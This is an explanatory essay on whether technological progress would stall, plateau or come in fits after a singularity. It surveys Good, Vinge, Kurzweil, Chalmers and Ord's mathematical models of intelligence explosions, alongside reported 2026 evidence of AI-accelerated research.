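# Why technological progress might stall or come in fits and starts, even after a singularity

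## What is the singularity, and what would it mean for progress to stall?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical moment at which machines, or people with technologically enhanced minds, surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange for ordinary humans to follow. Many who expect it also expect progress to keep accelerating afterward, as smarter machines build still smarter machines and technology that would have taken centuries arrives in years or months. Others expect progress to stay uneven both before and after such an event, with bursts, long plateaus and reversals. The several thinkers who developed the idea did not all mean the same thing by it.

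The statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. The loop is now usually called recursive self-improvement. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses that term broadly, including for cases in which humans still do nearly all the work and cases in which the gains quickly fizzle out, so recursive self-improvement in this sense need not lead to an explosion.

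Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the word "singularity". In a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) applied it to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, whether in computers, in networks, in people closely joined to computers, or through biology. Past that point, he wrote, "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), he wrote that events beyond the singularity are as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm. Other writers dispute whether superhuman minds, runaway speed and unpredictability belong together.

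In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) argued that each stage of technology supplies the tools for making the next, that cheaper and more useful technology attracts more resources, and that when one method reaches its limit, as the shrinking of transistors eventually must, another replaces it. He estimated that the rate of progress was doubling every ten years, and extrapolated that the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He used "singularity" to mean the period when progress becomes so fast that people today would experience it as "a rupture in the fabric of human history". The rate of growth stays finite in his account, and he expected humans to keep up by merging with their technology.

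### Where AI stands in December 2026

None of this is remote now. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checkers.

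Good's loop has started as well. The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks studying research at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI assistance. The estimate of the speed-up is uncertain. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times if one includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

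That led the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to change its forecast. It now expects AI that outdoes the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has announced that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself*, 2026). This suggests that Anthropic does not think AI that improves itself is decades away.

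What happens next depends on whether the speed-up causes further speed-ups. Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans, within a year. A single doubling of pace is equally consistent with the start of runaway acceleration and with a one-time step up to a new steady rate.

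### Four shapes of growth

Most arguments about the future of technology assume, openly or not, one of four curves.

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, so the doubling time stays constant. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity increases, so each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. That date is a mathematical singularity, which is a property of a model and is distinct from Vinge's event. Logistic growth, often called an S-curve, starts out like an exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling.

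In the table below, all four quantities start at 1 and initially rise at a rate of 0.1 per period. The exponential one grows by about 10.5 per cent each period and doubles roughly every seven periods. The hyperbolic one takes five periods to double, then two and a half to double again, then one and a quarter, and so on. These doubling times add up to 10 periods, so the quantity becomes infinite at period 10. The logistic one has a ceiling of 5.

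| Period | Linear | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 1.59 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 1.90 | 2.46 | 2.18 | 10.00 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.72 | 2.33 | infinite |
| 20 | 3.00 | 7.39 | 3.76 | – |
| 50 | 6.00 | 148.41 | 4.96 | – |

After two periods the highest figure is only about 4 per cent above the lowest, a gap too small to detect with measurements as imprecise as METR's. The exponential and the logistic stay close for much longer. They still differ by less than 4 per cent at period 5, although the exponential will go on to pass 100 and the logistic will never reach 5.

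Kurzweil argued that people underestimate the future because they extrapolate from recent experience, and a short stretch of an exponential looks like a straight line. He illustrated this with the inventor of chess, who asks the emperor for one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. Halfway across the board, the inventor has about 4 billion grains, or one large field's worth. The full board would take 18 million trillion. But by Kurzweil's own arithmetic, the last squares would require rice fields covering twice the surface of the Earth, so the doubling has to stop before the board is full.

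Ord also warns optimists that an exponential often turns out to have been the early part of an S-curve, and the same could be true of a hyperbola. He is not sure that anyone who models intelligence explosions believes capability will literally become infinite. The modellers claim that a hyperbola might describe much of the growth in capability better than equally simple alternatives, until some factor missing from their equations becomes dominant.

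The choice of curve may not matter much for the next year or two. Lifland and colleagues tried several methods, some extending a straight line and others an exponential, and got dates for superhuman AI researchers between early 2027 and mid-2028. But the curves diverge in the longer run, and a good fit to the data of 2026 does little to show which curve progress is following.

### Three claims that people confuse

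Someone who doubts runaway progress may believe that no singularity will occur, that one will occur but progress will then level off, or that one will occur and progress will then be irregular. Each claim needs different evidence.

Vinge himself took seriously the possibility that there would be no singularity. In 1993 he considered that single neurons might do far more computing than most researchers believed, which could leave the computers of the day as much as ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Engineers would then fail to automate the design of better hardware, so performance would level off in the early 2000s. People would live in a golden age that was also "an end of progress".

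In a 2007 talk, Vinge described a fuller mechanism, which he called the Age of Failed Dreams. In this scenario, programmers never learn to write software that exploits the machines they have, and large automation projects collapse however much money their backers spend. Buyers lose interest in faster chips they cannot use, manufacturers relax their schedules, and improvement stops even though no physical barrier is in sight. Basic research in related materials science also stagnates, partly because it depended on each new generation of computers. Vinge still thought the singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic future. The events of 2026 are strong evidence against the Age of Failed Dreams, which assumed the software would never come, but weaker evidence against the general point that an industry can stall for lack of demand well before it reaches physical limits.

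The second claim, that progress levels off after a singularity, is compatible with nearly everything Good and Vinge predicted. Ord allows that capability might not plateau until it is many orders of magnitude above where it began. Technology would then be unrecognisable to anyone alive now, but it would have more or less stopped improving. "Stall" here means a long period in which technological capability rises little or not at all, however high it already is.

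On the third claim, superhuman minds arrive and progress continues, but in spurts, with halts and setbacks. A setback here means a loss of capability, output or knowledge that someone then has to recover. The nearest thing in Vinge's work is a scenario he called the Wheel of Time, in which natural and man-made disasters repeatedly devastate civilisation and it recovers each time. He offered this as a future without a singularity and thought it more plausible than a lasting golden age, though he admitted that we know almost nothing about how deep or long such cycles would be. The scenario might also apply after a singularity, because superhuman minds might prevent more disasters and repair the damage faster, but would also have more powerful means of causing them. A setback also does not rule out a later explosion. Ord notes that somewhat richer equations than the standard ones allow capability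 to dip for a while and then still grow towards infinity.

Showing that machines cannot match human thought would support only the claim that no singularity will occur, at least through AI. Physical limits are a reason to expect progress to plateau eventually, but they have no bearing on whether it is steady until then. Even a long history of wars and collapses is not evidence that progress has an upper limit.

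### Capability, output and the way people live

"Progress" also lumps together three things that can move at different speeds. Capability is what a civilisation knows how to do, output is what it makes and how much, and social change is how the first two affect the way people live.

Capability can rise with hardly any effect on output, as it would with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It can also go partly unused. Between 1957 and about 1980, engineers learned to send people and machines into orbit and beyond. But in 2007 Vinge complained that lifting a kilogram into low orbit still cost $5,000 to $10,000, the same as around 1980, and that this kept payloads pitifully limited.

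Social change also happens at its own pace. Kurzweil observed that the general public noticed nothing when the internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years during the 1980s. A decade later it again quadrupled in two years, from 20 million to 80 million nodes, and the effect was conspicuous. Vinge thought the gap between technology and its use might become permanent if machines never surpassed human intelligence. In that case, he wrote, we would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

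So an economy could double in size every year while science discovered nothing new, and a society that knew how to do almost anything could choose to do very little of it. Either might count as a stall, depending on what we measure.

The main arguments for uneven progress differ in whether they concern capability, output or the way people live. Diminishing returns to research affect capability, because if each discovery makes the next one harder to find, knowledge grows more slowly for the same effort. The argument from slow-moving sectors is about output, because brilliant machines add little to total production while some indispensable task still takes as long as before. When money, materials and talent go to other uses, only the composition of output changes at first, and capability suffers later because fewer people and machines are doing research. War destroys output and disrupts how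 people live, but it could raise or lower capability, since armies pay for inventions and also wreck laboratories. With deliberate restraint, people decide how they want to live and then limit what anyone may build or find out accordingly. Physical limits affect capability because the laws of nature restrict what is possible, and they affect output because only so much energy and matter is within reach.

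## Is the singularity one coherent idea?

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, tried to settle this with Vinge, who had popularized the word. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's essay. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and a two-week open discussion followed on the email list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to two points: people will plausibly create superhuman intelligence if technical progress continues for another few years, and progress will then become "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He also had dramatic opinions about how soon this would happen and how fast the change would be, but he did not include them in his definition. Hanson more or less gave up, because he had assumed that Vinge's concept was specific enough to criticise and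 now thought Vinge meant little more than that superhuman minds would bring big changes.

The symposium was more useful than Hanson's disappointment suggests, because several commentators split the idea of a singularity into claims that could be true or false independently of each other.

### How the claims come apart

The philosopher Nick Bostrom found three claims in Vinge's essay: technological progress will at some point become extremely fast (verticality), someone will create minds well beyond the human level (superintelligence), and nobody can know what happens after that (unpredictability). If the first two turn out to be true but we can foresee a good deal of what the superhuman minds do, we could say either that the singularity did not happen or that it happened and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people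 do not misunderstand one another. Vinge partly answered it by calling verticality "just a plausible side effect" of superintelligence.

Bostrom's own example was nanotechnology, meaning machines that build almost anything molecule by molecule. He expected that nanotechnology without superintelligence would bring very fast progress by the standards of 1998, but not a singularity, because people would still need years to design complicated machines and medical instruments. Vinge agreed, and even expected progress to level off as the design problems became too complex for human minds.

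Superhuman minds could also arrive without any acceleration. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes a model in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises in a straight line. If humans stood at 100 on some scale and machines started at 10 and gained 3 points a year, the machines would catch up after 30 years and keep gaining at the same rate. Their overtaking us would probably feel like a sudden leap, because we notice differences between minds much more when they are near our own level than when they are far below it.

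The future can also be unpredictable without superhuman minds. Alexander Chislenko, another of the commentators, thought that it had already become unpredictable for most people by 1998, since nobody had a relevant model of how modern civilisation develops.

The writer Damien Broderick reported Sandberg's own list of meanings in the symposium. In a transcension, people become something more than human and unknowable, perhaps by augmenting their brains or moving their minds into computers. A prediction horizon is a date after which events become too strange for us to predict or understand. An inflection point is the moment on an S-curve when growth begins to slow.

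People rarely have the inflection point in mind when they talk about a singularity, but it matters a lot here, because it makes the singularity the moment at which progress starts to slow. Sandberg later wrote the curve as

dX/dt = rX(K − X)

where X is what people know, K is everything there is to find out, and r sets the pace. While X is small, K − X hardly changes, so growth is close to exponential. It is fastest when X reaches half of K. After that, the shortage of things left to discover outweighs the advantage of having more knowledge to build on. The logistic quantity in the earlier table of growth curves rises faster and faster until just after period 11, when it reaches 2.5, half its ceiling, and then more and more slowly. Someone living in period 11 would see the fastest change in history and might easily mistake it for the start of a runaway.

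By 2009 Sandberg had collected nine meanings of "singularity". One was a "complexity disaster", in which growing interconnection raises the rewards of progress but also makes the system less stable, until a crisis changes how the system behaves. Another was infinite progress in finite time, which he thought few if any people find plausible.

These meanings tend to conflict when stated strongly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who also contributed to the symposium, later sorted the field into three schools in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The schools emphasise accelerating change, an event horizon and an intelligence explosion. He thought their core claims support one another, but their strong versions tend to contradict one another. For example, someone who describes the year 2099 by extending the past trend in computer chips beyond the arrival of superhuman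 AI assumes that we can see past the horizon and that smarter designers would not speed up the trend.

### Can we know anything about what comes afterward?

The commentators attacked unpredictability more than any other part of the idea. Vinge was surprised, because in his experience most people objected to the possibility of human-level machines.

Vinge compared humans trying to understand their successors with goldfish trying to understand us. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because they seem incapable of abstract thought. Humans have general language, which lets them express and work through an enormous range of ideas, including ideas about minds unlike their own. So the gap between us and our successors may not resemble the gap between goldfish and us. Hanson expected us to understand much about a far more capable mind, at least in outline. The details might be too much for one person,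 but groups already manage systems that no member fully understands.

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this, and said he had come to find it more plausible over the previous five or ten years. He imagined a being whose conscious mind is not much deeper than a human's but draws on a vast amount of unconscious processing, like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. He still leaned intuitively towards the strong claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. But he defended with any confidence only the milder claim that progress in their world would be different in kind and harder to know about.

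We can also predict things we do not understand. The programmer Hal Finney pointed out in the email discussion that butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, and that some humans do try to catch them. The butterfly has a correct and useful model of one aspect of human behaviour without understanding why people collect butterflies.

The physicist Michael Nielsen offered some predictions that do not depend on psychology. If relativity is right, no intelligence will send signals faster than light. In 1982, physicists used only facts known since the 1920s to show that quantum mechanics forbids a machine that copies unknown quantum states. Computer scientists have proved that some solvable problems take impractically long. Nielsen's example was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of working out what an enormous circuit does from a compact description of it. A superhuman mind could solve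 small cases but would run out of time and space on quite modest ones. Vinge conceded that these were good examples of clear goals that nobody could attain.

Later work on the limits of knowledge supports Nielsen's approach. Scientific American describes a proof by David Wolpert, a computer scientist at NASA, that there are facts about any universe that its inhabitants can neither learn by experiment nor predict by computation. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that physicists have found undecidability, a limit on prediction that goes beyond chaos, in collections of quantum particles and in classical systems like ocean currents. These results suggest that superhuman minds will also sometimes fail to predict events, so we should not assume that all their plans will work, though the results do not tell us what such minds will want or build.

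Bostrom had a more practical objection to unpredictability, the claim that nobody can know what comes after the singularity. This is much stronger than saying that we happen to know little. If it were true, we could not tell how our actions now would affect the outcome, so there would be no point in trying to steer toward a good one. That would be unwelcome, but it does not prove the claim false. Bostrom's better evidence was that he could make reasonable predictions. He expected a superintelligence to spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several competing agents, he expected economics to explain some of their behaviour. And since people would create the first superintelligence, he thought we could use its values to predict roughly where the future was heading, unless its creators made a serious mistake and gave it values they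 had not intended.

Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* defends the idea that the singularity's outcome is unpredictable by saying that we can expect profound change, and the need for urgent action, without knowing what the change will be. This is reasonable, but it gives up the strong claim that we can predict nothing about what follows the singularity, because "the changes will be profound" is itself a prediction.

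Vinge made plenty of predictions himself. He attached a 1996 essay to his replies, describing a worldwide network of billions of reasoning nodes, many of them superhuman, whose identities merge for large problems and split into smaller ones when that is more efficient. Competition among them resembles gene exchange among bacteria, so the losers' knowledge survives. Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" had become a "mental block" for people who might otherwise think seriously about such futures, and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who used it to shut down discussion. Vinge replied that he liked to speculate, and that if the transition were slow, speculating would be "a matter of life and death".

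### The case against guessing

Yudkowsky took the other side in 1998. He argued that we picture the unknown by taking our ordinary assumptions and adding one imagined change. He traced those assumptions to evolution, the large-scale behaviour of matter, and the ways mortal beings compete and cooperate, and he thought none of these causes would survive superintelligence. He therefore held that anyone making an argument about life afterward should be able to program it into an AI that started with no human assumptions.

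This is a good test, and many forecasts fail it. Some assume that superhuman minds would get bored or resent their makers because people would. Some forecasts of stagnation fail too. Those that expect progress to stall because committees are slow and voters are easily frightened assume that the future will still have committees and voters. Whether war would interrupt progress depends on whether there would be more than one agent, whether their goals would conflict, and whether resources would be limited, all of which Yudkowsky left open. But Nielsen's limits pass the test, since the speed of light does not depend on how anyone behaves. Yudkowsky also made predictions of his own. He was confident that human civilisation would not survive the transition, and he expected superintelligence to turn the Earth and Sun into computing elements.

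The philosopher of AI Murray Shanahan (2012) gives a different reason why superhuman minds might be inscrutable. Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. Understanding depends on a shared form of life, including biology, values and culture, and an AI more capable than any human might share even less with us than a lion does. This may be right about understanding, but zoologists can still predict a good deal about when lions hunt and how many of them a piece of land can feed. We need that kind of knowledge to forecast whether progress will be smooth.

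If the strong claim were true, it would not support the expectation of runaway progress, because we would be equally unable to foresee endless acceleration, a permanent halt or a series of collapses.

### Chalmers's version

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguished three senses of "singularity". In the loose sense, ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. His own argument needs neither unpredictability nor infinite growth. It uses what he saw as the core sense, Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not the machines also get faster at an accelerating rate.

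He then defined three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises: there will be AI before long, AI will soon lead to AI+, and AI+ will soon lead to AI++. Each premise has the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems.

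Chalmers defended the premise that AI will arrive by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should eventually manage it too. In 2010 he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, a forecast that now looks too cautious.

The step from human-level AI to smarter-than-human AI (AI+) depends on how people build the AI. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at reproducing does not produce smarter children. A perfect simulation of a brain is no smarter than the brain. Engineers took the machine learning route, where they can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer, so the method that reaches the human level should also go past it.

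The step to superintelligence is harder to defend because it relies on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough to reach a hundred times the starting level. But Chalmers also considered the possibility that a 10 per cent gain allows only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The gains would then never stop, but they would add up to only about 21 per cent. Hanson had already objected in 1998 that design tasks tend to get harder as designers get smarter. The step to superintelligence depends on which of these is closer to the truth, which can't be settled by definition.

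Chalmers anticipated a further objection, that there may be no single thing called intelligence. His argument needs only some ability that makes a system better at building systems with that same ability, and programming is a plausible candidate. Other abilities would then improve only to the extent that they correlate with it. Chalmers found it more plausible that science would keep up than happiness would. So even an intelligence explosion could change some parts of life very fast and others hardly at all.

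The defeaters leave a lot of room for interruptions. Chalmers listed disasters, disinclination and active prevention, and gave the example of a nuclear war that sets technology back enormously. His timescales are also long, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. In *The singularity*, written after 26 commentaries on the paper, Chalmers (2012) still defended the claim that superintelligent systems will exist within centuries unless specific conditions prevent it.

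### Is it a religion?

Many people have noticed that the singularity resembles the end of the world in religious prophecy. In the 1998 symposium, the science-fiction writer David Brin placed it in a long line of hopes for a higher state of being. Most of these hopes were spiritual, but he also included those of the Marxists and Freudians who expected rational theories to bring general happiness, and of the enthusiasts who promised nuclear power too cheap to meter. The philosopher Max More thought the idea combined technological excitement with Christian hopes of apocalypse and a new age. He expected a "surge" instead, a large but continuous acceleration.

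*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how critics have accused Kurzweil in particular of making a religious argument. He treats growing order as the purpose of technological change and the singularity as humanity's destiny. When documentary makers asked him whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." But inferring destiny from a trend is a much older habit. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams began with the doubling of coal output, extended his law of acceleration to thought, and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

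In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, called the singularity a myth and accused its believers of "sloppy reasoning" and "wishful thinking". He denied that progress was accelerating. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aircraft, antibiotics and computers, while child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent. He thought the inventions of his own lifetime mattered much less. He also objected to extending trends without asking what drives them. In 2002, people could send 2 bits a minute to a computer through a brain interface, and by 2006 they could send 40. Enthusiasts concluded that the interfaces would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that they had ignored the limiting factor, how hard the user has to concentrate to send each bit.

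The point about trends is strong against anyone who relies on a curve alone. It is much weaker against Good and Chalmers, who describe a mechanism and can be wrong only if one of its steps fails. Nordmann's comparison with his grandmother is about daily life, and capability can rise a long way before daily life changes. He could also reasonably complain in 2008 that believers had little evidence except charts. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, though rough, is now evidence of a different kind.

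None of this settles whether a singularity will happen. People can believe something because it comforts them and still be right. Enthusiasts for atomic energy in the 1950s promised far too much, but the reactors worked. Brin himself thought a singularity highly likely, partly because he found the alternatives too awful to accept, which is a poor reason to believe it. Vinge noticed the same temptation in himself when he read Yudkowsky's claim that the singularity was both good and inevitable. He observed that many successful ideologies have made both claims about themselves, and that sometimes both are true.

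The resemblance gives us a reason to discount believers' confidence, since they might feel just as sure if the arguments were bad. The same goes for people who enjoy seeing grand ambitions fail and so find a stall easy to believe in.

### Which versions allow for uneven progress

Long plateaus and serious setbacks would be fatal to some versions of the singularity and harmless to others.

| Version | What it implies about the pace of progress | Would stalls and setbacks contradict it? |
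|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology as a whole keeps speeding up | Yes, if they were long and widespread |
| Infinite progress | Growth becomes infinite at a finite date | Yes, if they delayed growth past that date |
| Strong unpredictability | Nothing that we can know | No, but nobody could forecast them either |
| Mild unpredictability | Progress becomes harder to understand | No |
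| Intelligence explosion | A rapid climb to superintelligence, absent defeaters | Only during the climb, and only without a defeater |
| Inflection point | Progress peaks and then slows | No, it predicts a slowdown |
| Complexity disaster | Growth becomes unstable and ends in a crisis | No, it predicts a disruption |

Infinite progress is the easiest claim to give up. Vinge denied that anything would become infinite, and the physicist Gregory Benford remarked in the symposium that a simple "resistive term" in the equations is enough to prevent it. Nielsen's examples refute strong unpredictability. Perpetual acceleration might be true, but accepting it requires evidence that each exhausted technology will always have a successor.

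Chalmers's cautious form of the intelligence explosion is the version of the singularity that best survives the criticism, and it is specific enough to be wrong. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a later critique, divides such hypotheses into a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that this acceleration will cause a break in human history. Chalmers gives a quantity and a reason for it to grow, but his argument stops once superintelligence exists, so even a century-long stall after that would not refute it.

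## What would it take for progress to run away to infinity?

Hardly anyone expects capability to become literally infinite, but the conditions under which it does so in an equation matter because an acceleration ends when one of them fails. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that these conditions are harder to meet than recent economic models of AI imply.

### When progress speeds up progress

Let A stand for some measure of AI capability. Many models of recursive self-improvement use the equation

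dA/dt = kA^r

The left side is how fast A rises, k sets the overall pace, and r describes how much a better system helps build an even better one. If r is 0, a better system gives no help and growth is linear. If r is between 0 and 1, growth is faster than linear but eventually slower than any exponential. If r is 1, doubling capability doubles the speed of progress, which gives exponential growth. If r is above 1, doubling capability more than doubles the speed of progress, and growth is hyperbolic. In research, r depends largely on how quickly good ideas get harder to find.

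The roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised by how little it takes for equations of technological progress to reach infinity. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) first assumes that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the power of computers. If a constant number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace, the result is Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer power. If computers do the research instead, their power becomes infinite at a finite date. Moravec thought the multiplying assumption was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so he weakened it. He still found a singularity when computing power rose only as the square of knowledge, as it would if the number of computers and the power of each one both grew in proportion to knowledge. He found none when total computing power grew only in proportion to knowledge.

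Four years later, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) gave a formula for exponents just above 1. If r is written as (n + 1)/n, the solution is A = (n/(n − t))^n, which becomes infinite at t = n. In the table, A starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 100 per cent per unit of time.

| Exponent r | A after one unit of time | When A becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
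| 1 | 2.72 | Never |
| 1.01 | 2.73 | After 100 units |
| 1.1 | 2.87 | After 10 units |
| 1.5 | 4.00 | After 2 units |
| 2 | infinite | After 1 unit |

As long as the exponent stays above 1, moving it closer to 1 delays the point at which the curve reaches infinity but doesn't eliminate it. After one unit of time, the curve with exponent 1.01 is only half a per cent ahead of the ordinary exponential.

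Explosive growth is common in this family of equations, and avoiding it takes a deliberate choice. Sandberg noticed that economists often make that choice. He describes modellers who rejected any equation in which knowledge becomes infinite, or starts from nothing, at a finite date, which left them with only exponential growth. He objected, as Ord does, that an equation doesn't have to hold forever to be useful.

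### Faster than every exponential but never infinite

The power kA^r is only one way in which the speed of progress might depend on capability. Ord replaces it with any function f(A). A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and adding up these times from the starting level A₀ all the way to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

A reaches infinity at t* if the total is finite, and never reaches it otherwise. Ord also requires f(A) to be positive at every level. If it falls to zero at some level, A stays there permanently, however explosive growth would have been at higher levels, because the speed of progress in this model depends only on A.

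Doublings make the condition easier to see. When f(A) is A, every doubling takes equally long, so infinitely many take forever. When f(A) is A², growth is hyperbolic and each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many take only a finite time. The case f(A) = A log A lies between these two. Its doubling times eventually shrink like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These also approach zero, but their total grows without limit, though so slowly that it takes more than 12,000 terms to reach 10.

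Growth of this kind is doubly exponential. With the right unit of time, each value of A is the square of the one before, so if A starts at 10, it goes to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. After ten periods it has more than a thousand digits. A eventually overtakes every exponential, but it is still finite on every date.

Kurzweil preferred this form. In a discussion with Vinge and Moravec, he argued that the internet's value to each user rises with the logarithm of the number of users, so its total value to n users is n log n. He could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Sandberg doubted Kurzweil's earlier equations, in which computing resources grow exponentially at a fixed rate, regardless of knowledge. Knowledge presumably helps people produce more computers, and Sandberg pointed out that this feedback would bring the singularity back. Logarithmic feedback would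 be too weak to do so, but there is no obvious reason why the feedback should be that weak.

Ord gives a case similar to Kurzweil's, in which A is the number of AI researchers and each benefits slightly from the others' work. He finds this plausible, but small changes to the assumptions would alter the result. Squaring the logarithm restores the singularity, as Moravec showed, and a modest shortage of new ideas slows growth below A log A. If AI improved continuously, as these equations assume, Ord would treat growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite as a minor case.

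### How long each round takes

AI improves in rounds. A person or system designs and trains a better model, and only then can that model help with the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. He compares it to the delay in the feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Steps that short hardly matter, but the steps in AI development can last months or years.

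Take f(A) = A² again, with A starting at 1. In the continuous version, A reaches infinity after one unit of time. If we instead add A² once per round, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. After ten rounds it is more than 200 digits long but still finite, because a finite number of finite gains cannot add up to infinity. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date, so there is no singularity, however much each round achieves.

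This implies Ord's theorem, that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the durations of the rounds add up to a finite number and the gains add up to infinity. Ord names the first condition after Zeno, the Greek philosopher who puzzled over how a runner could complete infinitely many stages. Easily meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other.

| Duration of round n | Gain in round n | Result |
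|---|---|---|
| 1 | A² | Extremely fast growth, never infinite |
| 1/n | Enough to multiply A by 2^A | Even faster growth per round, never infinite |
| 1/2^n | 1 | Infinite after 1 unit of time |
| 1/2^n | 1/2^n | Total gain of only 1, despite infinitely many rounds |
| 1/n^1.01 | 1/n | Infinite after about 101 units of time |

In the bottom row, A has gained only about 70 by halfway to the date of infinity, after about 10^30 rounds. With 1 per cent of the time left, it has gained about 460. Nobody living through this would call it runaway progress, whereas the growth in the top row would overwhelm any society within a few rounds. We therefore can't judge whether growth is alarming just from whether its equation has a singularity.

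Generation time is also easy to confuse with doubling time. If each round achieves more than the last, the doubling time can fall towards zero while every round still takes six months. Shrinking doubling times indicate that growth is faster than exponential, but it can become infinite only if generation times shrink too.

### Solomonoff's example, with a floor

The oldest worked example comes from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher. In Ord's simplified version, AI runs on computers and does the research that makes them faster. Whenever computers double in speed, the AI works twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the next ones take 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on, and the infinite series takes 4 years in total.

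Now suppose that each doubling takes at least 3 months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to produce a new generation of chips.

| Year | Speed with no floor | Speed with a 3-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 4.75 | – | 256 |
| 5.75 | – | 4,096 |
| 9.25 | – | 67 million |

The two versions are identical until year 3.75. From then on, the version with the floor doubles four times a year, so it grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 a year. One second before the end of year 4, the version with no floor has completed 26 doublings and reached 67 million times its original speed. The version with the floor reaches the same speed about five years later.

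With the floor, growth is exponential only because every round multiplies speed by the same factor. If each round added a fixed amount, growth would eventually become linear. If later rounds more than doubled speed, growth would keep accelerating but never become infinite.

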